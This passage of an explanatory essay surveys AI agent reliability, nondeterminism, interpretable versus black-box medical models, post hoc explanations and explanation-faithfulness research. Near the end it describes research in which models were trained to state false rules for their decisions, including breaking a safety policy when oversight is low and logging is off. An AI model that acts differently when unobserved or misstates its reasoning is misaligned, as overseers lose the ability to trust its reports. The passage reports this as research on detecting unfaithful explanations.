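That agent also scores 0.80 for calibration and 0.81 on the Brier measure, which the study reports as 1 minus the loss. An agent that claimed to be certain of every answer would get almost the same figures (0.5, 0.80 and 0.80). If the real agent had reported 80% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.84. A user would therefore have done better to ignore its stated confidence and rely on its overall success rate.

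Some of the improvement in calibration may reflect higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes much better calibrated if its success rate rises from 30% to 80%, though its discrimination doesn't improve. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained for calibration deliberately, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private.

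GPT-5.5's confidence is more informative, with a discrimination score of 0.74 and a Brier loss of 0.18. Since its outcome consistency matches system B's, a forecaster who knew its success rate on every task would still have a Brier loss of about 0.09. Roughly half of GPT-5.5's loss comes from variation between attempts, which no forecast made beforehand could remove. The other half comes from the gap between its confidence and its chance of success on each task. A better predictor could reduce that half, but removing it completely would require knowing how GPT-5.5 performs on each task over many attempts.

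### Limits and objections

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of tools and instructions for each, and neither involves medicine or flying. Results can differ a great deal between tasks. GPT-5.5's consistency score, for example, is 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Another language model judged the safety violations, and it can make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice and weighting of the measures are also open to dispute.

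The dashboard includes no models newer than the paper's. According to the dashboard, the team hadn't yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so the results can't show whether newer models are more consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, so reliability needs no separate measure. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But current models are far from 100% accuracy, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two models can have the same success rate while one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks each time, like systems A and B.

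This reply is convincing for tasks on which models still fail often. As accuracy approaches 100%, the possible difference shrinks, because a system that succeeds 99% of the time can't have a best possible loss above about 0.01. The remaining errors may still matter in high-stakes work. A hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year at 99% accuracy makes 1,000 mistakes and would want to know where to look for them.

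The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say users should weight the measures to suit the application. There is less reason to want varied outcomes in medicine, though a second attempt that reaches a different diagnosis could warn a doctor that the first is doubtful.

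Pan and colleagues argue that average accuracy measures what a system is capable of, not how dependably it performs. In their view, a system that detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person has behaved reliably. A benchmark that credits only right answers would score this as a failure.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating how probable each possible next token is. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

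In practice, setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model's results consistent. Rabanser and colleagues did so where they could, and agents' results still varied. They left reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on their default settings because users can't change the temperature on these models. Some of the variation in those models may therefore come from random sampling. They also warn that their results may overestimate reliability for anyone who uses a higher temperature to improve accuracy.

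The variation at temperature zero begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

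According to the post, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the order changes mainly because servers process requests from many users together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and it changes with how busy the server is. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the order changes because a chip's parallel processors finish at slightly different times. This is rarely the cause, according to the post, because a typical language model's calculations don't depend on which processor finishes first.

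Most of these rounding differences have no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, by Chugh, describes a test in which the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers had one token and eight had another. In total, the runs produced 80 different answers.

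Thinking Machines Lab rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 runs then gave the same answer, but the model ran more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding these methods to SGLang, a program for running language models. It reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, compared with a 61.5% slowdown for the lab's version. SGLang can also repeat an answer at higher temperatures by reusing the number that starts the sequence of random choices.

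This work shows that engineers can make a language model repeatable if they accept the drawbacks. Repeatability matters in fields such as aviation, where regulators expect flight-critical software to run deterministically, but it doesn't make the model's outputs predictable. If system B ran deterministically, each exact request would either always succeed or always fail, so its outcome consistency would rise from 0.64 to 1.0. Its accuracy would still be about 90%, and someone seeing a request for the first time could still do no better than forecast a 90% chance of success.

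Repeatability also applies only when the input is exactly the same. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning, then compared agents' success on these versions with their success on the original. The dashboard's scores range from 0.96 down to 0.76, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its success rate. A hospital's deterministic model could therefore give a different answer about the same patient when another doctor words the same facts differently.

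## Does using an interpretable model cost accuracy?

An interpretable model might help a doctor predict its answers, which running a language model deterministically doesn't do. Researchers disagree about whether a hospital that chooses an interpretable model has to accept more mistakes.

One view is that interpretable models are usually less accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) says that developers must often trade accuracy against intelligibility, because the most accurate methods, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, usually produce models that people can't follow. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) still describes this trade-off as well known.

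Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and blood pressure. She says complex models often perform no better than simple ones on such data once it is properly prepared. She also criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart is not based on data and has no units on either axis.

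### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Rudin argues that if the set of nearly equal models is large, it probably includes at least one that people can follow.

This argument doesn't prove that a simple model exists for any particular task. It is most convincing when the outcome depends heavily on things nobody recorded. No model can predict very accurately whether someone will be arrested in the next two years, so a short list of rules may be as accurate as any other model. If a complex model is nearly perfect, far fewer models can match it, and a simple one is less likely to be among them.

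Someone also has to find the simple model. Rudin describes a search for the model that minimises

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

For a list of rules, the size is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A ten-rule list is therefore worth choosing over a three-rule list only if its error rate is at least seven percentage points lower.

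Searches like this can take too long to be practical, although the algorithm that produced Rudin's three-rule arrest model took less than a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, reports that methods designed to keep models small take significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can require more computing and expertise, but thinks this is a smaller burden than the consequences of using a flawed model for high-stakes decisions.

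Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret risk score used in American courts. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model had rates of true and false positives and negatives similar to those of COMPAS. This is good evidence that the courts gain little from COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. By Rudin's account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it doesn't show what modern machine learning can do. She also cites studies in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

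A complicated model may also be less accurate in use than in tests, because more inputs leave more room for typing errors. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of the inputs to COMPAS, over half of all forms will contain an error. If mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one, compared with about 3% of forms with three inputs.

Interpretability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the models' results, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and trying again. Its most accurate models were small ones built this way. A benchmark that runs every algorithm once on the same table would not measure this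 gain.

### The pneumonia models

The best-known argument for interpretable models in medicine comes from a project in the mid-1990s. According to Caruana and colleagues, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients.

Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a fixed weight. AUC (area under the curve), which the Princeton study also used to assess agents' confidence, measures how often a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The neural network put 14 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order, and logistic regression 23.

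The researchers also tested a system that learned readable rules, including the misleading rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, which made them less likely to die. A model that rated new patients with asthma as low risk could have led doctors to send them home without that care.

Nobody saw this rule inside the neural network, but the researchers inferred that it must have learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have corrected this pattern, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried about similar unknown patterns. For instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them change its weight by hand.

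The project thus gave up a good deal of accuracy for a model that it could check. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried to avoid this sacrifice with a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve instead of a fixed weight. The model reads a value off each curve and adds the values up:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

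The model then converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). A patient with a total score of −2.2 has about a 10% risk of dying. A fever above 41.5°C would add at least one point, raising that patient's risk to about 23% or more. Doctors can check whether each curve makes medical sense.

Caruana's team trained this model on the records of 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two black-box methods that combine many decision trees. The comparison didn't include a new neural network, which might have scored slightly higher, since neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset in the 1990s.

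The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a curve that the researchers could set to zero or redraw. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, two patterns that the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, though the curves couldn't show whether they had. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the 1990s neural network had also learned such patterns. Nobody noticed because the rule-based system hadn't produced rules about them. A readable model used alongside a black box can therefore reveal some of the black box's problems but miss others.

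Asthma patients did die less often in the records, so removing that curve would make the model safer but would probably lower its accuracy slightly on a standard test against those records. Some of a black box's measured advantage in accuracy may likewise come from patterns that a hospital would want to remove.

### How large is the gap?

Some recent comparisons show almost no gap in accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tests an explainable boosting machine, the same additive kind of model as Caruana's, on survey answers from 88,413 people. It scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost, a popular black-box method that adds up many small decision trees. The best of the other models listed, a large pretrained model called TabICL, scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.005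 as unimportant. The interpretable model took a tenth of a second to make predictions for everyone, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report a larger gap. They compared four kinds of black box with simpler models on public datasets. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with one curve per feature and 0.883 for a linear model. Only eight of their 13 real datasets involve sorting cases into two classes, the task for which AUC measures performance, and just three of those are medical. The others include spam emails and wine quality.

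Selbæk and Hammer attribute the difference between 0.917 and 0.900 to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Their additive model has no terms for pairs of features, so a model that does, like Caruana's, might recover part of the loss. But 0.917 is an average, and a hospital would choose the best black box for its task, which could be further ahead.

An AUC of 0.917 instead of 0.900 means that, in every 1,000 pairs of one person with the outcome and one without, the model ranks 17 more pairs correctly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and that the scores of the ill and the healthy each follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the hospital sets each model's threshold to flag 10% of healthy people, both models will give 90 false alarms, but the black box will find about 75 of the 100 ill patients and the additive model about 70. How serious this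 gap is depends on whether the five additional patients missed by the additive model only need a later test or lose their chance of treatment.

Pollack and colleagues measured how much accuracy an interpretable model loses in a real medical decision about donor kidneys. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that American teams recovered from deceased donors were never transplanted. Organisations offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and it deteriorates while they search. They can place a kidney faster by offering it out of sequence, but then they pass over people higher on the list.

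The team's models estimate p, the probability that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. If the kidney stays in sequence and nobody accepts it within those offers, the team assigns a penalty of 1. Taking it out of sequence unnecessarily has a penalty of 0.5. The expected penalty is 1 − p for staying in sequence and 0.5p for leaving it. The two are equal when p is two-thirds, so a kidney should stay in sequence only if p is at least that high.

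Two interpretable models make the decision, a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a larger collection of trees. Each model calculates a 99% confidence interval for p and decides only if the whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. When both abstain or they disagree, the system defers the case. In practice a person could review it, but in the study XGBoost decided. The results for 21,574 test kidneys were:

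| How the rules handled the kidney | Share of kidneys | Accuracy, rules | Accuracy, XGBoost | Average cost, rules | Average cost, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models decided and agreed | 79.4% | 0.849 | 0.853 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree decided | 7.8% | 0.565 | 0.658 | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set decided | 6.4% | 0.606 | 0.653 | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | – | 0.704 | – | 0.202 |
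| All kidneys | 100% | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.143 | 0.131 |

Overall, the interpretable system's decisions cost 9.1% more than XGBoost's. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one of the system's two interpretable models reached a decision. These were often kidneys of middling quality, which were also difficult for XGBoost. On very good and very poor kidneys, the two interpretable models nearly always agreed and did almost as well as XGBoost.

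The 9.1% figure probably understates how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models alone, because the combined system's results include XGBoost's decisions on the deferred kidneys. The decision tree alone had an accuracy of 0.788, about twice as far behind XGBoost as the combined system. However, all of these models did better than a rule based on the score that doctors already use to rate kidneys. XGBoost was 7.6 percentage points more accurate than that rule, and the combined system kept about four-fifths of the improvement.

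The test set included 2,738 kidneys that went unused even though they weren't in the poorest-quality group. XGBoost would have sent 2,079 of these out of sequence, and the interpretable system 1,920. The difference of 159 kidneys is the most concrete estimate of the performance lost to interpretability here, but it isn't a count of lost transplants, because nobody knows how many of these kidneys would have been transplanted or how well they would have worked.

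A hospital could use the rules where both interpretable models agree and XGBoost for the rest. This would remove about two-thirds of the extra cost, leaving the total cost roughly 3% above XGBoost's. The hospital would then rely on the black box for about a fifth of cases, including most of the difficult ones.

Because the accuracy gap depends so much on the task, Rudin's weaker policy proposal seems easier to defend than a general claim that interpretable models do or don't cost accuracy. She suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. A buyer could then see how much accuracy the black box adds.

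### Images, sound and text

Rudin's argument is weakest for data that doesn't come in meaningful columns. "Age" means the same thing for every patient, but one pixel in a chest X-ray may show lung in one patient and rib in another, so a rule about that pixel's brightness would be useless. A neural network avoids this problem by building its own features from combinations of pixels, but people usually can't understand those features. Sound recordings and text raise the same problem, since a single sound sample means nothing alone and a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

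Rudin acknowledges that deep learning performs much better than older methods on images, and that interpretability is harder to define there. She maintains that developers can still build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, separates a strong version of interpretable design, which uses only simple models, from a moderate one, which combines deep learning with parts people can interpret. He favours interpretable design in medicine but thinks the strong version may not be feasible.

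His example of the moderate version is a network by Barnett and colleagues (2021) that examines mammograms by imitating how radiologists reason from earlier cases. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) describes how such networks generally work. During training, the network learns a small set of typical examples, called prototypes. It then compares each new image with the prototypes and bases its prediction on the similarities. A doctor can see which prototypes influenced the prediction and judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant.

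But a neural network still calculates the similarity between tumours. The doctor can see which earlier tumour the network matched to the patient's, but not why it rated that match above another. The network is therefore only partly interpretable, though more so than an ordinary black box.

Bektaş and Gönen argue that medical models must be interpretable by design but concede that simple scores may lack accuracy on complex data. But in their genetics example, a model that grouped genes by biological function predicted tumour volume at least as accurately as random forests, a black-box method, while using far fewer features. Unlike pixels, though, genes already have names and known functions.

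Being able to check the model would also be especially useful for images. Grote cites a 2021 study of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many were highly accurate in tests but relied on clues such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. The kidney and heart studies used only tabular data, so they can't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by insisting on an interpretable model for scans.

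### Can people predict what an interpretable model will do?

A person who can follow a model's calculation could predict its output, but may not have the time or patience. Caruana's pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could read in one sitting. His team built a second model of the same kind to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It performed almost as well as the best black box (an AUC of 0.7833 against 0.7835), but it has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues consider it intelligible because a doctor can list the terms that matter most for one patient, usually fewer than 100. Nobody could work through all the terms for each patient, so the model would fail Lipton's test.

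*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people could predict a model's estimates, in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. They saw details of New York apartments and the model's estimates of their prices. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its calculation or only the result. They guessed what the model would estimate, then saw its estimate and gave their own estimate of the price.

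Participants who saw the calculation of a two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow those estimates more closely. Seeing the calculation also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its estimate for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded participants.

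The participants were laypeople estimating apartment prices, so doctors or pilots might respond differently. They also had to judge one case at a time. In the pneumonia project, by contrast, researchers found the asthma rule by studying the model before anyone used it on patients, when they had time to ask where the pattern came from.

An interpretable model can make that kind of review much shorter. Pollack and colleagues point out that clinicians could check the 113 rules behind their system's decisions instead of 21,574 kidneys. As a trial, they had an AI agent compare the rules with medical research. The agent recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight.

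One of those eight sends some otherwise good kidneys out of sequence because the donor had a high level of creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. The agent cited recent studies in which selected kidneys with such injuries did no worse after transplant. Like the asthma rule, this one accurately reflects what hospitals did but may be a poor guide to what they should do. Pollack and colleagues describe the audit as exploratory and say its recommendations need fuller clinical review.

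## Can an explanation given afterwards make up for unpredictability?

Clinicians could read all 113 of the kidney system's rules before a hospital used them. They can't do that with a black box, so a hospital that chooses one for its accuracy may ask for post hoc explanations instead. An explanation given after an output can't make that output more predictable, but it could help a doctor decide whether to act on it or anticipate what the program will do next time.

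### Four explanations of one score

Suppose a program estimates the risk that a patient with an infection will need intensive care. Nobody at the hospital can follow its calculation, but for patients with normal or raised values it amounts to this:

risk (%) = 5 + 2 × (temperature − 37) × (breaths per minute − 15)

A patient with a temperature of 39°C who takes 25 breaths a minute has a risk of 5 + 2 × 2 × 10 = 45%. The program flags anyone above 25%. Because it multiplies the two values, neither a fever nor fast breathing raises the risk on its own.

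LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates how the program behaves for patients similar to a given patient. As Selbæk and Hammer describe it, the method generates slightly different patients, runs the program on them and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to those closest to the real patient. The simple model is usually linear. Here it would add about 20 points for each extra degree and 4 for each extra breath. From these figures a doctor can see how sensitive the score is to each value for patients like this one, but not how different a patient can be before the figures become inaccurate.

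SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the gap between this patient's score and a baseline among the inputs. The baseline is normally the program's average prediction, but a simpler one is a patient with normal values, whose risk is 5%. That leaves 40 points to divide. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each contributes. If temperature comes first, it contributes nothing, because breathing is still normal, and breathing then contributes all 40 points. In the other order, temperature contributes all 40, so each input gets an average of 20. These credits add up to the whole gap, but they don't show that neither input raises the risk without the other.

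A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, such as "The program would not have flagged you at 38°C." Patients can understand this without mathematics. It would be equally true that the program would not have flagged the patient at 20 breaths a minute, so someone has to choose which explanation to give. The explanation is also about the program rather than the illness, so paracetamol might bring the temperature down to 38°C and remove the flag without treating the infection. For a pilot, a counterfactual might be that a collision-avoidance system would not have advised a climb if the other aircraft had been 300 feet lower. That could be useful in training, but a pilot with seconds to respond can't study it.

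A language model doing the same job could generate an explanation in words: "The risk is high because the patient has a fever and is breathing fast." This is the easiest explanation to read, and here it is correct, but it leaves out the numbers and the multiplication. The model could also have generated an equally plausible sentence attributing the risk to the patient's age, which the formula ignores.

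A doctor might use the LIME and SHAP figures to predict the program's score for other patients. With SHAP, she might divide each 20-point credit evenly, which gives 10 points per degree and 2 per breath.

| Patient | Program's score | Prediction from LIME | Prediction from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.5°C, 26 breaths | 60% | 59% | 52% |
| 37°C, 25 breaths | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 37°C, 15 breaths | 5% | −35% | 5% |

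LIME works well for a similar patient but gives an impossible answer when both values change a lot. SHAP is right about the healthy patient only because that patient was the baseline, and it is off by 20 points for the patient with no fever.

SHAP doesn't offer such predictions, since its credits describe a single case. Selbæk and Hammer added a similar step to turn explanations into predictors, then checked how well the predictors reproduced the black boxes' outputs on new data. SHAP did best on real datasets, where features tend to be related, but a simpler method that plots the average prediction for each value of a feature did slightly better on artificial data with unrelated features. They also damaged some explanations on purpose to see whether standard quality measures would give them worse scores. Measures that reward simplicity scored the damaged explanations better than the intact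 ones, so a good quality score is weak evidence that an explanation describes the program correctly.

### The objection that the explanation comes from another model

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that post hoc explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding". They say a second algorithm learns to imitate the black box's outputs, and the hospital presents the imitation's reasons as the black box's own. The imitation can't be perfect, because then it would be no different from the black box. Its reasons may therefore have nothing to do with why the black box produced its output.

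How much this matters depends on where the imitation fails. Suppose it matches a program's output on 95 of 100 scans, and the other five all come from children. Despite the high overall agreement, a doctor treating one of those children would get an explanation of something the program didn't do. LIME's −35% is a similar failure, since its figures for the first patient come with no warning that they don't apply to a healthy one.

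The objection applies better to LIME than to counterfactuals or SHAP. Babic and colleagues mention counterfactuals as another kind of explanatory model, but a counterfactual found by rerunning the black box with a changed input is true of the black box itself. The credits SHAP assigns to the inputs can add up exactly to the black box's real score. These two methods mislead by leaving things out, and a better imitation of the black box wouldn't fix that.

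Babic and colleagues also point out that explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. After a mistake, investigators who relied on the explanation would be studying an approximation of the function that made the decision. If the system used several black boxes, they would have to combine several partial explanations.

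Instead of explanations, Babic and colleagues suggest letting users ask for the program's output on altered inputs. In the example, the doctor could enter 37°C and see that the score drops to 5%, without having to work it out from SHAP's credits. This gives her accurate information about any case she tries, but she may not think to try the one that would reveal a problem.

### The case for approximate explanations

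*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a program's reasoning. The three authors accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a black box. They also acknowledge some damaging evidence, including a 2018 study in which such methods produced reassuring explanations of untrained models.

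They note that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on them anyway. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect explanations only from software. But it doesn't show that explanations from experts and software are equally reliable, and a colleague can ask a doctor follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a heat map.

Hatherley and colleagues make a better argument about what they call functional understanding. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false, and a doctor could likewise learn from an approximation how a program's outputs respond to its inputs. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which post hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's outputs would change. They also suggest combining several explanations to make misleading ones less harmful.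 In the example, a doctor who saw both methods' predictions for the patient without a fever, 5% and 25%, would at least know that one was wrong.

They also argue that explanations can help doctors justify their decisions. But an explanation of why the program flagged a patient doesn't show that the flag is right. *Data over dialogue* (2025) likewise argues that medical AI has neglected justification because of its focus on explanation. Hatherley and colleagues would therefore add information about who built the system, how its developers tried to avoid bias and how reliable it is. Much of the justification then comes from the program's record, which a hospital could consult without an explanation of each case.

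They add that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. They imagine a manager who rejects a technical improvement, citing a lack of money, when he actually fears for his own role. The lack of money may be a good reason to say no. But they concede that such a justification can't reliably guide anyone's actions, because the manager would still say no if the money appeared, and a colleague who believed him would expect a yes. An explanation can therefore justify one output without helping anyone predict the next.

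The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Babic and colleagues mainly oppose requiring explanations for medical device approval, and they accept that researchers can use explanations to generate hypotheses. Hatherley and colleagues call post hoc explanations useful but don't claim that they solve the black-box problem. Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors is a separate question that requires evidence about clinicians at work.

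### Can people predict more after reading an explanation?

Researchers can test directly whether an explanation makes a system more predictable. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases:

1. A predictor, who may be a person or another AI model, sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question. The predictor says how the model will answer the changed version.
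2. The predictor does the same again with the model's explanation of its original answer.

The explanation's value is the difference in accuracy between the phases. The first phase is needed because people can often guess what a model will do without help.

An explanation can pass this test even if the system behaves badly. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to refuse a request if, and only if, it contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy because it would block history questions and allow many dangerous requests. But if the explanation is accurate, a reader can predict every refusal, including the mistaken ones.

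In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the test with 28 volunteers. They used yes/no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explanations by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

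With 700 questions in each phase, the gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that the sample limits what they can say about small effects. They write in their abstract that explanations consistently improved accuracy, but for two of the seven kinds of follow-up question the volunteers did no better or slightly worse. The rise in confidence is closer to what Babic and colleagues feared.

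Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also answered the follow-up question. One mentioned US programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheap school lunches, and a volunteer used this to predict GPT-4's answer about who is guaranteed lunch. Others were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a volunteer to assume that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

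When Hong and Roth used language models as predictors, the gains were much larger, at about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The models could decline to predict, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. The models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so AI predictors are a doubtful substitute for people.

Two other recent studies used AI predictors and reached different conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations helped predict the behaviour of every language model it tested. It also found that a model's own explanations contained information an outside observer couldn't supply, which suggests they are more than plausible stories about the answer.

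*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended requests. Five AI predictors, the strongest of them Claude Opus 4.8, tried to anticipate what two Qwen language models would do when the request changed. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations didn't help. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong.

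The second study is probably more relevant to high-stakes work, because a doctor most needs an explanation when a program makes a mistake or does something odd. She may also resemble the strong predictors. If she can already predict the program well, a confident but false explanation can only make her predictions worse.

### Does a model's stated reasoning match what determined its answer?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually determined the output. Prediction tests measure this only indirectly, because nobody knows what determined an ordinary language model's output.

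Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Pando* by planting the cause themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes/no decisions from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of those facts. In one scenario, the model decided whether to break a safety policy, and its real rule might be to break it when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70.

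A third of the models were trained to state their real rule. Another third were trained to state a false rule based on entirely different facts, such as the user's lack of authorisation, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI agent then saw 10 of a model's decisions and tried to predict 90 others.

When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any tool for examining the model's internals. When they were false or missing, the best tools improved the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points. These tools measure how strongly each input affects the output, much as LIME's slopes do. Several other tools did not reliably help.

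Zhong and colleagues trained models to give false explanations, and their results show that a model can follow its real rule over 95% of the time while describing a different one. A hospital therefore can't take a model's accurate diagnoses as evidence that its explanations are accurate. Because the false explanations were trained into the models, the results don't show how often ordinary models give them. Zhong and colleagues consider their test easy, because the rules were short and the models small, and they expect real audits to be harder.

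Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but Hong and Roth found no clear advantage in this reasoning over explanations written afterwards. Step-by-step reasoning improved the stronger AI predictor's accuracy by 14.9 percentage points, compared with 15.6 for the later explanations. According to Zhong and colleagues, earlier research had shown that a model can write fluent reasoning that doesn't reflect the computation behind its answer.

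### Teaching grandmasters to expect AlphaZero's moves

The AlphaZero study tried to make a superhuman program more predictable by teaching people from examples, without explaining individual moves in words. Schut and colleagues first looked for ideas that the program used and human players didn't. They compared AlphaZero's internal activity along the line of play it chose, z⁺, with its activity along lines it rejected, z⁻. For each idea, they searched for a list of numbers, v, that solves this problem:

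minimise the sum of the absolute values in v, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The condition requires the pattern v to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected ones. Minimising the sum pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, which keeps the pattern simple. Schut and colleagues call each resulting pattern a concept.

The team next kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of them. The team then dropped 27.1% of the rest because they weren't specific enough to AlphaZero's games.

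The four grandmasters each worked on puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, without being told what the concepts were. After studying AlphaZero's lines of play, they matched nearly half of its moves, up from a quarter. The largest individual gain was five puzzles out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

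Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers had controlled for this when teaching the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved more with examples of a concept than with random positions from the program's games. No grandmaster studied random positions for comparison, so the human results don't show whether the players learned the concepts or learned to expect surprises. Either would help someone who only wants to predict the program.

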